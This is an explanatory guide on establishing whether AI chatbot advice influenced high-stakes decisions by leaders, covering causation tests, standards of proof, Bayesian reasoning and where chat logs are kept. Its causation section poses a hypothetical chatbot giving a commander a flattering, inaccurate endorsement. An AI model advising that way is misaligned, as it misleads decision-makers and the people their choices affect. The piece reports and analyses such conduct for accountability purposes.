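# How to establish whether an AI system's advice influenced a leader's high-stakes decision

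## What the question is and who asks it

Presidents, ministers, police chiefs and military commanders now consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems, directly or through their staff, before making decisions that can cause people to lose their lives, money or liberty. Someone may later need to find out whether the system's advice influenced the decision. On 28 October 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Donald Trump to ask whether he had sought advice on his official duties from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). A few weeks before Trump ordered US forces to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Grok had reportedly predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's fall. Nothing made public so far shows that Grok's answer determined Trump's decision,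 according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

### What an AI system gives a decision-maker

A chatbot such as Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large body of existing text. The user enters a prompt, which may be a question or an instruction, sometimes with documents attached, and the model returns an output, such as an answer, forecast, ranking, summary, draft or recommended plan. For an investigator, AI advice is any output that bears on a decision, whether or not anyone asked for a recommendation. A summary that drops one of four options is therefore advice, and it can influence the decision more than an open recommendation because the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

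A consultation occurs when the leader, or someone working for the leader, puts a question to an AI system and receives an answer. The log is the stored record of the consultation, including the prompts, outputs, times, account and model version. The times show whether the advice came before or after the decision, and the account helps identify who asked. The model version matters because companies often replace their models, and a newer one may give a different answer. Even an unchanged model's answers may vary. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) cites an August analysis by Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who noted that chatbots can respond differently to identical questions. An investigator without the log therefore cannot recover the original answer by asking the chatbot again.

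An investigator also can't tell from a complete log where the advice came from. Many chatbots list sources beneath an answer, but the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is no reason to believe the model generated the answer from those sources in particular. The investigator can use the list to see what the leader could have checked.

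Some leaders and officers get advice from a decision-support system without ever typing a prompt. This is software that takes in an organisation's own data and presents assessments, priorities or proposed actions during ordinary work. It may use a language model or other statistical methods, and its output may be a map, a risk score or a list of targets.

Users of either kind of system are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves, and so to follow its output or miss what it does not flag. Psychologists study this bias in experiments. It matters to an investigator because a person who accepts advice without checking it may leave no trace of deliberation in the minutes or in memory.

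### Three routes to the leader

AI advice reaches a leader most simply when the leader asks for it. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. Two months later, Major General William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* in The Business Times. In September 2026, Trump confirmed to reporters that he used AI but declined to say how. Because the speakers chose to make these remarks, they show that the practice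 exists in several governments but not how common it is.

A leader who consults a chatbot directly leaves a log in their account, and perhaps copies on a device and on the company's servers. Other people may also witness the exchange. The public's knowledge of Grok's answer about Venezuela comes from an official who was in the room, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans*. The difficulty for an investigator is that the log may be outside every official system. If a leader uses a private phone, or a visitor's, no government archivist controls the account that holds the record. Raskin and Garcia seem to have had this in mind, since they asked specifically about chatbot use in the presence of people from outside government, such as Musk.

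In the second route, a member of staff uses the chatbot and passes the result upward, often in a document that doesn't show a chatbot was used. Sometimes a sign of it remains by accident, as when the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress from Florida, issued a summary of an amendment to a defence bill with text generated by Claude still in it. More often, the evidence is in the staff member's own log, in successive drafts, or in an error that nobody in the office would have made without a chatbot. For example, Raskin and Garcia cite a CNN report that US forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship when officials discovered that the author of an intelligence report had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

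A leader who receives AI advice through staff can truthfully deny having used AI. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to a freedom of information reply described by Tech.eu. But a government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. One tool, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. A minister who reads the resulting summary receives AI advice without having consulted an AI tool. A staff member's log of the AI use may not survive. The US National Archives holds that agencies should keep a record of AI use and its results when they rely on them in making decisions, but it lets each agency judge which uses are for personal convenience and which create federal records,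 as FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* explains.

In the third route, nobody has to seek advice, because a decision-support system is already part of the workflow. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the Pentagon used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, whose software the defence department uses routinely. Lidovky.cz's *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho* relays the Journal's report and a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, that Grok enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 missiles at 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the war with Iran. Stanley's claim warrants some scepticism, because the Trump administration used it in court to defend the running of an xAI data centre.

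A system of this kind can leave the fullest technical record of all, showing which data came in, what appeared on the screen, who approved it and when. But it tends not to record people's reasoning. Stanley's figures work out at roughly one target every three minutes, and although many people presumably worked in parallel, few of them can have written down why they agreed with a given entry on a list. A president who approves an operation is even further removed and may never see the system that shaped the plan, and evidence that officers used AI to carry out an attack doesn't show why the president ordered it.

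### Who investigates, and what each wants to know

Courts ask about liability, so a claimant has to show that someone owed a duty, breached it and so caused harm. AI advice can be relevant to breach, because relying on it may have been careless, or to causation, because it may explain how a careless decision came about. Judges can compel evidence, and they apply a fixed standard of proof, but they answer only the questions that the parties bring.

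Legislatures want accountability, which is broader and less clearly defined than influence. Raskin and Garcia, the senior minority-party members of two House committees, requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on ten areas. According to press reports, these include retention policies, contracts with chatbot vendors, limits on entering classified information, cybersecurity safeguards, past incidents and a description of the president's own chatbot use. Only the description would bear directly on whether a chatbot influenced him. The other items concern who else could read or manipulate the exchange, which matters to a legislature even if the advice changed nothing.

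Inspectorates, the standing bodies that examine police forces and other public services, look for fault by measuring conduct against a professional standard. An inspector can therefore criticise a chief who passed on unchecked AI output without settling whether the chief would have made the same decision without it. A military inquiry meant to prevent a recurrence has less need to assign blame. It has to identify the cause, or more often several causes and their relative weight. For example, Raskin and Garcia cite Bloomberg's reporting that the strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children was due "in part" to overreliance on AI. An inquiry would have to establish how large a part overreliance played, and at which stage.

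Historians try to explain why the leader made the choice, usually years later, and they cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. They depend on what others preserved, so some have gone to court to protect records in advance. In April 2026, the US Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official papers public property, was unconstitutional. The American Historical Association then litigated to preserve White House papers and electronic messages. Members of Congress filed a brief in the case, according to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force.

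These differences in purpose can lead to different findings from the same facts. Suppose a commander has settled on a plan, then asks a chatbot about it, receives a flattering and inaccurate endorsement, and goes ahead. A court may find that the endorsement had no effect. An inspectorate may still fault the commander for entering secret plans into a commercial product. A historian would treat the episode as evidence that the commander was seeking reassurance.

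### Why the question is hard

A leader can consult an AI system without being influenced by its advice. In October 2026, for example, President Lee posted Gemini's answers on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answers supported his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings, and critics accused him of governing by chatbot. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that Lee had called for the agency chiefs' attendance since January, and that he said he cited Gemini to expose the flaws in the criticism, not because he lacked the answer. His explanation is self-serving, but the dates favour it, because an answer to critics of a decision can hardly have caused that decision. Gemini's answers may have influenced how he defended the policy, or his willingness to persist with it, but those are separate claims that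 would need their own evidence.

Agreement between the output and the decision is weak evidence too. Several of Lee's opponents put the question to Gemini and reported answers that went against him. One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused him of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". If she was right, Gemini agreed with the president because of how he asked the question. A leader's decision and a chatbot's output may also match because both reflect a view that is common in newspapers and briefing papers. Disagreement does not rule out influence either. Kristersson said he had asked, among other things, whether his government should think the complete opposite. When a leader uses a chatbot in that way, the output might influence a decision that contradicts it.

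Leaders' own accounts of AI's influence may be unreliable. Some will play down their reliance on AI to protect their authority, and others will exaggerate it to look modern or spread the blame. Institutions also add their own interpretations. After General Taylor's remark made headlines, the Eighth Army's office issued an explanation of what he had meant, The Blaze reported. Even an accurate statement may cover less than it seems to. The British reply concerned ministerial business, but the Telegraph had earlier reported that Narayan used ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, and what a minister learns privately can carry over into official work. People are also often poor judges of what influenced them, and someone affected by automation bias may sincerely but wrongly remember having checked the AI's advice. When a journalist asked Bryson how anyone could tell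 whether a president who uses an AI assistant remains in control, she replied that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and put her trust in the institutions that hold a leader to account.

### The order of the work

Each kind of evidence is weak alone, so the order in which an investigator takes it up matters. The investigator first establishes which output and which decision the claim concerns, and whether it alleges that the leader only saw the advice or that the advice changed the outcome. The investigator then works out where traces of the consultation are likely to be, asks their holders to preserve them, and uses any available legal powers to obtain them. After obtaining the log of the consultation, the investigator compares it with what the leader did and when. If the material came through staff, this includes tracing it from document to document until it reaches the leader.

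Interviews are more useful after the witness and the investigator have seen the records, because without them the witness can only offer an impression and the investigator cannot test it. Research on how people respond to advice then helps the investigator judge how much the leader was likely to have relied on it. The next step, and the hardest, is to estimate what the leader would have decided without the advice. If no log survives, the investigator has to reason from the timing, details in the decision that are unlikely to have come from anywhere but the AI output, and the reasons why the record is missing.

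## What it means to say that advice influenced a decision

"Influenced" is too vague a word for an inquiry. Someone who says that a chatbot influenced a minister may mean that the minister asked it a question, that she took the answer seriously, that the answer was among her reasons, or that she would have decided differently without it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. An investigator who chooses between them only after gathering the evidence will be tempted to pick whichever claim it fits.

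A US whistleblower case shows how much can depend on the wording. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job about a month after complaining a second time that traders were asking him to publish research that suited their business. The law required him to show that his complaints were a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. The trial judge told the jury that this covered anything that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision, and Murray won $903,300. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The majority held that a contributing factor must actually cause or help cause the decision, and that merely influencing it is not enough. One judge dissented, and Murray had cited decisions from ten other federal circuits that use the looser wording. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear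 the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so American courts still disagree about what the phrase means.

While deliberating, the jurors spotted another gap and sent the judge a note asking who "UBS" was. Did it mean the person with the final say, or also people who contributed informally, or even someone whose contribution was passive, along the lines of "I'm not fighting for him"? The same question arises in an inquiry into AI advice. If a chatbot's answer reassures a general, who then raises no objection at a meeting because of it, the answer has affected the minister's decision through the general's silence, and a search of the minister's phone will not reveal it. The claim under investigation should therefore specify the person the output reached, as well as the output and the decision.

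### Four grades of finding

The weakest finding is that the leader *consulted* an AI system, directly or through staff. A log entry from before the decision proves this, and a credible witness to the exchange may also be enough. Disproving it is harder, because the leader may have used a private phone even if the official account is empty. An investigator can reject the claim only if a search of every plausible account and device finds no consultation, or if the one consultation on record took place after the decision. For a decision-support system that produces output without being asked, the equivalent finding is that the output was displayed to the relevant person before the decision.

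A decision-maker has *considered* the advice if they weighed it. Good evidence of this includes follow-up prompts, notes in the margin, an instruction to staff to check a figure, or minutes in which somebody disputes the output. A reasoned rejection proves consideration just as well as acceptance does. Evidence that nobody opened the document, or that it arrived too late, refutes the claim that they considered it. A record that somebody opened it is not conclusive, because people open many papers without reading them.

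Advice *contributed* if it was one of the causes of the choice, which is close to what the Second Circuit required of Murray. The best evidence is that the leader's plan changed after the advice in a way that matches the output, ideally in some detail that is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. The advice did not contribute if the leader had already fixed the choice, as President Lee seems to have done months before he posted Gemini's answers, or if something else settled the matter before the advice arrived. Proof that the leader would have made the same choice anyway does not rule out contribution, because a choice can have two causes, each sufficient on its own.

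Advice was *decisive* if the leader would have chosen differently without it. Strong evidence would be a signed refusal that the leader withdrew after reading the AI's output, with no other news in between. Evidence that other advisers had already persuaded the leader, or that a standing policy supported the same choice, counts against it. No document can directly prove what the leader would have done without the advice, so the investigator has to estimate the probability that the choice would have been different, which statisticians call the probability of necessity.

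Advice can meet a higher grade of influence without meeting every lower one. For example, an officer with automation bias may approve a target because it is on the screen, without weighing anything. The output then contributed to the approval even though nobody considered it. An inquiry into such a case would be wrong to conclude from the lack of deliberation that the system had no influence.

### Timing, confidence, method and justification

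Advice can also affect how a decision is made without affecting what is decided. The Second Circuit gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The company would not have called the lawyers without the whistleblowing, but the whistleblowing may not have been one of its reasons for the dismissal.

Suppose a defence minister has already decided to order an air strike. An AI system's forecast of cloud cover leads her to bring it forward by two days. The system's reassuring estimate of casualties makes her confident enough to cancel a second reconnaissance flight, and its ranking of weapons persuades her to use a missile instead of a bomb. Afterwards, her staff have a chatbot draft the public statement. None of this shows that AI advice influenced her choice to strike, but most of it could matter a great deal, since striking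 two days earlier, for example, can change who is in the building.

Whether timing or method is part of a decision depends on how the investigator describes the decision. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern discusses a similar puzzle in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives as it would have anyway. In a simple description, the switch did not cause the arrival. Halpern shows that a description that lists each track separately can make the switch a cause under the same definition. An investigator should therefore describe the decision in the detail that matters to whoever is asking. A court hearing a claim about deaths in one building needs to examine the decision to hit that building at that hour, while a legislature asking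 why the country went to war needs only the decision to strike.

Influence on confidence is the easiest of these to miss, because the minister may sign the same order either way. It is more likely to show in the checks she skips, or later, if she refuses to reconsider.

### The but-for test and the problem of two advisers

Courts mostly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs. It is attractive because it isolates whether the act made a difference. Applied to advice, it tests whether the advice was decisive, meaning that the leader would have decided differently without it.

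The but-for test fails when two advisers recommend the same thing and either recommendation would have been enough. Suppose a minister is undecided about a strike. An AI system recommends it, and so does a general who has not seen the system's output. She approves the strike, but either recommendation alone would have persuaded her, so she would still have approved it if one of them had been missing. The test therefore implies that neither adviser caused the decision, even though both recommended it. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

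In another version of the case, the general telephones first, and the minister approves the strike while the AI assessment lies unopened on her desk. If the general had not called, she would have read the assessment that evening and approved the strike then. Clearly, only the general influenced her decision. But the test again gives the same result for both, because she would have approved the strike without the call and would also have approved it without the assessment. This is preemption, in which one sufficient cause produces the outcome before another can.

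Courts depart from the but-for test when more than one act would have been enough to cause the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American courts hold both parties liable when each of two culpable acts was sufficient, but only the first party when the first act preempted the second. West notes in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* that Scots courts also sometimes relax the test, asking whether the act made a "material contribution". Courts are less consistent when a small factor operated alongside a large one that was sufficient by itself, and AI advice may often be the small factor.

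Courts also tend to treat omissions differently from acts. When two people each had a duty to prevent a harm, and either failure was enough to let it happen, courts mostly hold neither liable. That rule would work badly for an inquiry into advice. If an AI summary and the general's briefing both left out the option of negotiating, the minister never saw it, and an investigator would want to record both omissions. These legal rules assign responsibility for harm, so an inquiry can use them only by analogy.

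### Two ways of repairing the test

A better test is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described and Wright later developed. As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) sets it out, a condition was a cause if it belonged to some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. The set does not have to include everything that happened.

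In the minister's case, the investigator lists conditions that actually held. The AI system recommended the strike, the minister read the recommendation before deciding, she was willing to act on any competent recommendation, and the aircraft were ready. Together these were enough for her to approve the strike. Without the recommendation, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the AI's advice was a cause. The general's advice was also a cause by the same reasoning, using a set of conditions that includes it and leaves out the AI's. Both contributed, but neither was decisive, because she would have approved the strike on the other's advice alone.

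The NESS test is difficult to apply because it is unclear what counts as "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking still look sufficient for death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright avoids this result by adding the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the original conditions were already sufficient, since she dies either way, and that it is unclear where to stop adding conditions. The unopened assessment on the minister's desk raises the same problem. It counts as a cause under NESS unless the investigator adds the condition that she read it before she decided, which NESS does not itself supply. This flaw matters less for an inquiry than for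 a philosopher, because any competent investigator would check whether she read it before deciding.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* replaces the list with a small explicit model. Let A be 1 if the AI recommended the strike and 0 if it did not. Define G the same way for the general, and let D be 1 if the minister approved the strike and 0 if she did not. If either recommendation was enough for her to approve, then D = max(A, G). If she needed both, then D = min(A, G).

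The investigator then applies the but-for test inside the model while holding other variables fixed. Under earlier versions of the definition, the investigator may suppose, subject to further conditions, that the general stayed silent, which sets G to 0. D then depends entirely on A, so the AI's advice was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the general's. The stricter version that Halpern published in 2015 allows the investigator to hold variables only at their actual values. The general did speak, so G must stay at 1 unless it is part of the proposed cause. Changing A alone then leaves D at 1, and D becomes 0 only if A and G both change. The two recommendations together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it.

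The case of the unopened assessment requires two more variables in the model, one for whether the general's call persuaded the leader and one for whether the assessment did. The assessment did not persuade her, so the second variable is 0. If the investigator keeps it at 0 and removes the call, she does not approve, so the call was a cause. Removing the assessment does not change her decision, whichever variables the investigator holds at their real values.

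| What happened | But-for | NESS | Halpern and Pearl, earlier versions | Halpern, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either recommendation was enough | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | Both are causes | The two together are the cause, each is a part |
| The minister needed both | Both are causes | Both are causes | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| The general called first, the AI assessment lay unread | Neither is a cause | The general's advice, if reading before deciding is a condition | The general's advice | The general's advice |

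The last two columns differ little in practice for an inquiry. It can find that the advice contributed if the advice was "part of a cause" under the 2015 version. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all versions, so decisive advice always contributed.

The choice of model matters more. Halpern and Pearl say that every causal claim is true only relative to a particular model, and they regard this as a strength. People can then debate whether the model fits the facts, but an investigator's choice of variables can also determine the answer. In one of Halpern's examples, either lightning or a dropped match would have started a forest fire. If the model includes a variable for "the match alone started it" but no equivalent for the lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. Similarly, an inquiry that asked only whether the general had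 persuaded the minister on his own would conclude that the AI caused her decision and the general did not. The opposite mistake is to leave out a variable for the AI's output, because the model can then never show that the output was a cause.

The result can also depend on the options each adviser has in the model. Halpern considers two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, when 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second did not cause the injury. If the first could also have discharged just 4 units, the second did cause it under the paper's definition, because its 13 units would then have made the difference. Suppose, likewise, that the general's strong support was enough by itself and the AI's mild support was not. Whether the AI's advice counts as a cause then depends on whether the general might realistically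 have given only lukewarm support. If an inquiry publishes its model with its finding, readers can see where it made such choices.

Since several advisers can all count as causes, Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a measure of how much responsibility each one bears. The score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this one. A voter on the winning side of an 11–0 vote scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote mattered. Each winning voter in a 6–5 result scores 1. The AI's recommendation scores 1 if the minister needed both recommendations and 1/2 if either was enough. If nine human advisers had agreed with the AI and any one recommendation would have been enough, the AI's would score 1/10. The measure shows how replaceable the advice was, not how persuasive the minister found it.

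An investigator who does not know which account of a decision is true can average over the possible ones. Suppose three accounts are equally likely: the AI's advice never reached the minister and she followed the general, it reached her and either the AI's or the general's recommendation was enough, or she needed both. The advice then has a two in three chance of having contributed and a one in three chance of having been decisive. Its expected responsibility is the average of 0, 1/2 and 1, which is 1/2. On the same evidence, the answer to "did the AI influence her?" seems to be probably yes if influence means contributing to the decision, and probably no if it means being decisive.

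### How sure the inquiry has to be

How probable a finding must be depends on who is making it. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The claimant wins if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. This standard is far higher, though courts put no official number on it. US law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some civil questions. In the example of the three accounts, a civil court could find that the AI's advice contributed but not that it was decisive, and a criminal court could find neither.

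The whistleblower law in Murray's case uses the intermediate standard. Once the employee has shown that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, the employer can escape liability by showing that the complaint was not decisive, because it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employer must show this with clear and convincing evidence, which is a heavier burden than the employee's. A separate statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act, is more generous to employees. The Second Circuit explains that under that law an employee can establish a contributing factor just by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. If the same rule applied to AI advice, a log entry showing that the leader saw the advice, followed by a decision a few days later, would count as proof of influence. A historian could not accept that rule, though it may suit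 a law meant to protect employees.

Inspectorates and military inquiries take their standard of proof from their own rules, and it is usually closer to the civil standard than the criminal one because they do not convict anyone. Legislative committees and historians generally have no fixed standard, so readers can judge a finding only if the committee or historian says how sure they are of it.

Intelligence analysts have standard terms for saying how likely something is. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties seven terms to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale and states that analysts use it to judge whether something has already happened as well as to make forecasts, so it suits an inquiry into a past decision.

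| ODNI term | Probability | UK government term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
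| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

Analysts' probability scales do not match the courts' standards of proof. A claim with a probability of 52% succeeds in a civil court, but an American analyst would call it a "roughly even chance", and the British scale has no term for it. An inquiry that reports to both lawyers and officials should therefore state which scale its terms come from.

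Both governments also separate the likelihood of a claim from confidence in the evidence behind it. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after examining their sources, their methods, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An inquiry might report that the AI's advice likely contributed to the strike, then say in a separate sentence that its confidence is low because the judgement rests on one witness and the log is missing.

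### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an investigator. In its simplest form it uses odds, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the new evidence, that the claim is true, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

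Suppose an investigator is assessing the claim that the AI's advice contributed to the minister's approval. The minister's past decisions suggest that such advice contributes about one time in five, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The investigator then learns that the minister changed the target to the one the AI had ranked first, an hour after receiving the output. The investigator judges that this had a 60% chance of happening if the advice contributed and a 10% chance if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The posterior odds are therefore 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. This meets the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one, and it counts as "likely" on both governments' scales.

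The result is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence gives 6 to 9, or 40%, and the claim would fail in a civil court too. Two investigators who agree about every document can therefore reach opposite findings, and if they do, they should compare their prior odds. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 6 would raise the original 60% to 90%, but only if it is independent of the first. An aide's memory of the change of target adds nothing if it comes from a newspaper report. A missing log can have its own likelihood ratio if the people who held it were more likely to lose it when it was damaging.

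The likelihood ratio also depends on the grade of influence. Suppose the log shows that the minister spent twenty minutes questioning the AI system on the morning of her decision. That is far more probable if she considered its advice than if she ignored it, so it is strong evidence for "considered". But a minister who was going to approve the strike anyway might well spend the same time looking for reassurance. The ratio for "decisive" may therefore be close to 1, in which case the log barely changes the odds.

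## Where traces of a consultation are kept

Many chat logs do not survive for long. A user can delete a chat in seconds, as the chief executive of the games company Krafton did, and the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) then usually erases its copy within 30 days. An investigator should therefore secure the account's chat history first and the provider's copy second, followed by phones and computers, the employer's logs, network and billing records, and other people's accounts and devices.

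Sometimes the order has to change. If the leader used someone else's account, that account comes first. If the investigator obtains a phone or computer that is still running, nobody should switch it off until an examiner has copied its working memory, which can hold text stored nowhere else.

### The account's chat history

The chat history holds the prompts and answers in order, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot all let the user download a copy. The history does not show who typed a prompt or whether anyone read the answer.

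A chat record may omit things that shaped the answer. ChatGPT can use memories, which are details it kept from earlier chats, and custom instructions, which the user writes once for all chats. Even a temporary chat, which stays out of the history unless the user saves it, can use both, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The investigator should copy both along with the chat, because the user can change them later.

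How far back the history goes depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, conversations stay in the account until the user or an employer's retention policy deletes them. xAI lets users of the Grok app and website keep chats for as long as they wish, but Grok on the social network X has separate rules (xAI, 2025). Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft keeps 18 months of Copilot history for signed-in users. A historian who gains access to a leader's accounts two years after a consultation may therefore find the ChatGPT and Grok chats intact and the Gemini and Copilot chats gone, even if nobody tried to hide them.

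Spoken conversations can leave a record too. Google collects recordings and transcripts of Gemini Live, its voice mode, and saves them in the user's activity if the Keep Activity setting is on. Copilot's export includes spoken prompts and answers as text, according to The Windows Club, a technology blog. A transcript may contain misheard words, so the investigator should ask for the audio as well. Google also warns that Gemini can activate by accident, for example after a noise that resembles its wake phrase, so an entry in a voice log does not always mean that the user consulted it.

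### The provider's servers

The provider may still hold a chat that the user has removed from the account. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, and its support staff can't restore it for the user in the meantime. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period for Claude, with longer ones for some kinds of data. These are the rules for personal accounts:

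| Provider | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary or private chat | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats it must keep for security or legal reasons, de-identified chats, files the user saved separately |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | Chats flagged as breaking its rules (2 years) and their safety scores (7 years), feedback (5 years), de-identified training data (5 years) |
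| Google | A separate Google policy applies | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read (3 years), data on how often the person uses Gemini (until they delete their Google account) |
| xAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats it must keep for safety, security or legal reasons, de-identified chats |

xAI's page dates from May 2025, but its consumer terms still allowed up to 30 days in August 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. This matters for the Grok answer about Venezuela, which came a few weeks before the attack of January 2026. If someone obtained it in Grok's Private Chat mode, xAI would ordinarily have erased it months before Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump in October. If it was an ordinary chat and nobody deleted it, it may still be in the account.

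Google's limit is much shorter, so an investigator who learns on a Tuesday about a temporary Gemini chat from the previous Friday is probably too late. The exceptions allow longer retention but are of limited help. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a copy may exist for three years without anyone being able to find it under the leader's name. After the text of a flagged exchange has been deleted, Anthropic's safety scores could still show that the exchange took place, but not what the leader learned from it.

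A court order can also lengthen retention periods. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed that such an order had led it to preserve deleted and temporary chats, VentureBeat reported. An investigator who can legally demand preservation should therefore do so before arguing about access. Deleted items can also stay in backups for weeks or months, depending on the provider, according to the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois.

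But a provider can also erase data that its users never asked it to delete. In July 2026, a researcher found that the coding assistant Grok Build was uploading whole code repositories. Elon Musk responded that his company, now called SpaceXAI, would delete "all user data" previously uploaded to it, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The promise was about the coding tool, but its literal wording could also cover ordinary chats. Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion. An investigator who is told that a log no longer exists has no clear way to verify that either.

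Organisations get different terms. When their software sends prompts directly to Claude, Anthropic normally deletes the prompts and answers automatically within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. xAI's enterprise terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, also provide for automatic deletion within 30 days of a session. Some customers sign a zero-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers.

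A provider may still have a record of the consultation despite a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's terms have exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy, and Axios reports that the company began keeping user data from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days despite zero-retention agreements with several customers. The investigator should ask which model the organisation used, and when, before ruling out a server copy.

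### Phones and computers

A device can hold a copy of the conversation or signs that it took place. *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Copilot store conversation history in plain text on Android and iPhone, while Gemini handles it differently. This is a blog summary of a study, so an examiner should check its findings against the version of the app on the phone. Files uploaded through ChatGPT's Mac app, however, go to OpenAI's cloud, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*

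If the leader used a web browser, its history usually shows when they opened a chatbot's site and often includes the address of the conversation. The cache, where the browser stores parts of pages, may contain fragments of the text. Both last until the user clears them or newer data replaces them. Screenshots can survive for years in a photo library or cloud backup, but they show only what someone chose to capture. The clipboard, which holds copied text, can connect an answer to the memo someone pasted it into, but the next copy or a restart often wipes it.

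Several research teams have tested what they can recover after a deletion, but they did not all delete the same thing. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) removed the app from a Windows 11 computer. Text that ChatGPT had written, including a mock bank email, was still in the computer's working memory if nobody had restarted it. Traces of the app in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, survived even a shutdown. The team used one computer, reported no success rate and did not test disk encryption. Removing the app is a weak way to hide a chat, because the conversation normally remains in the online account.

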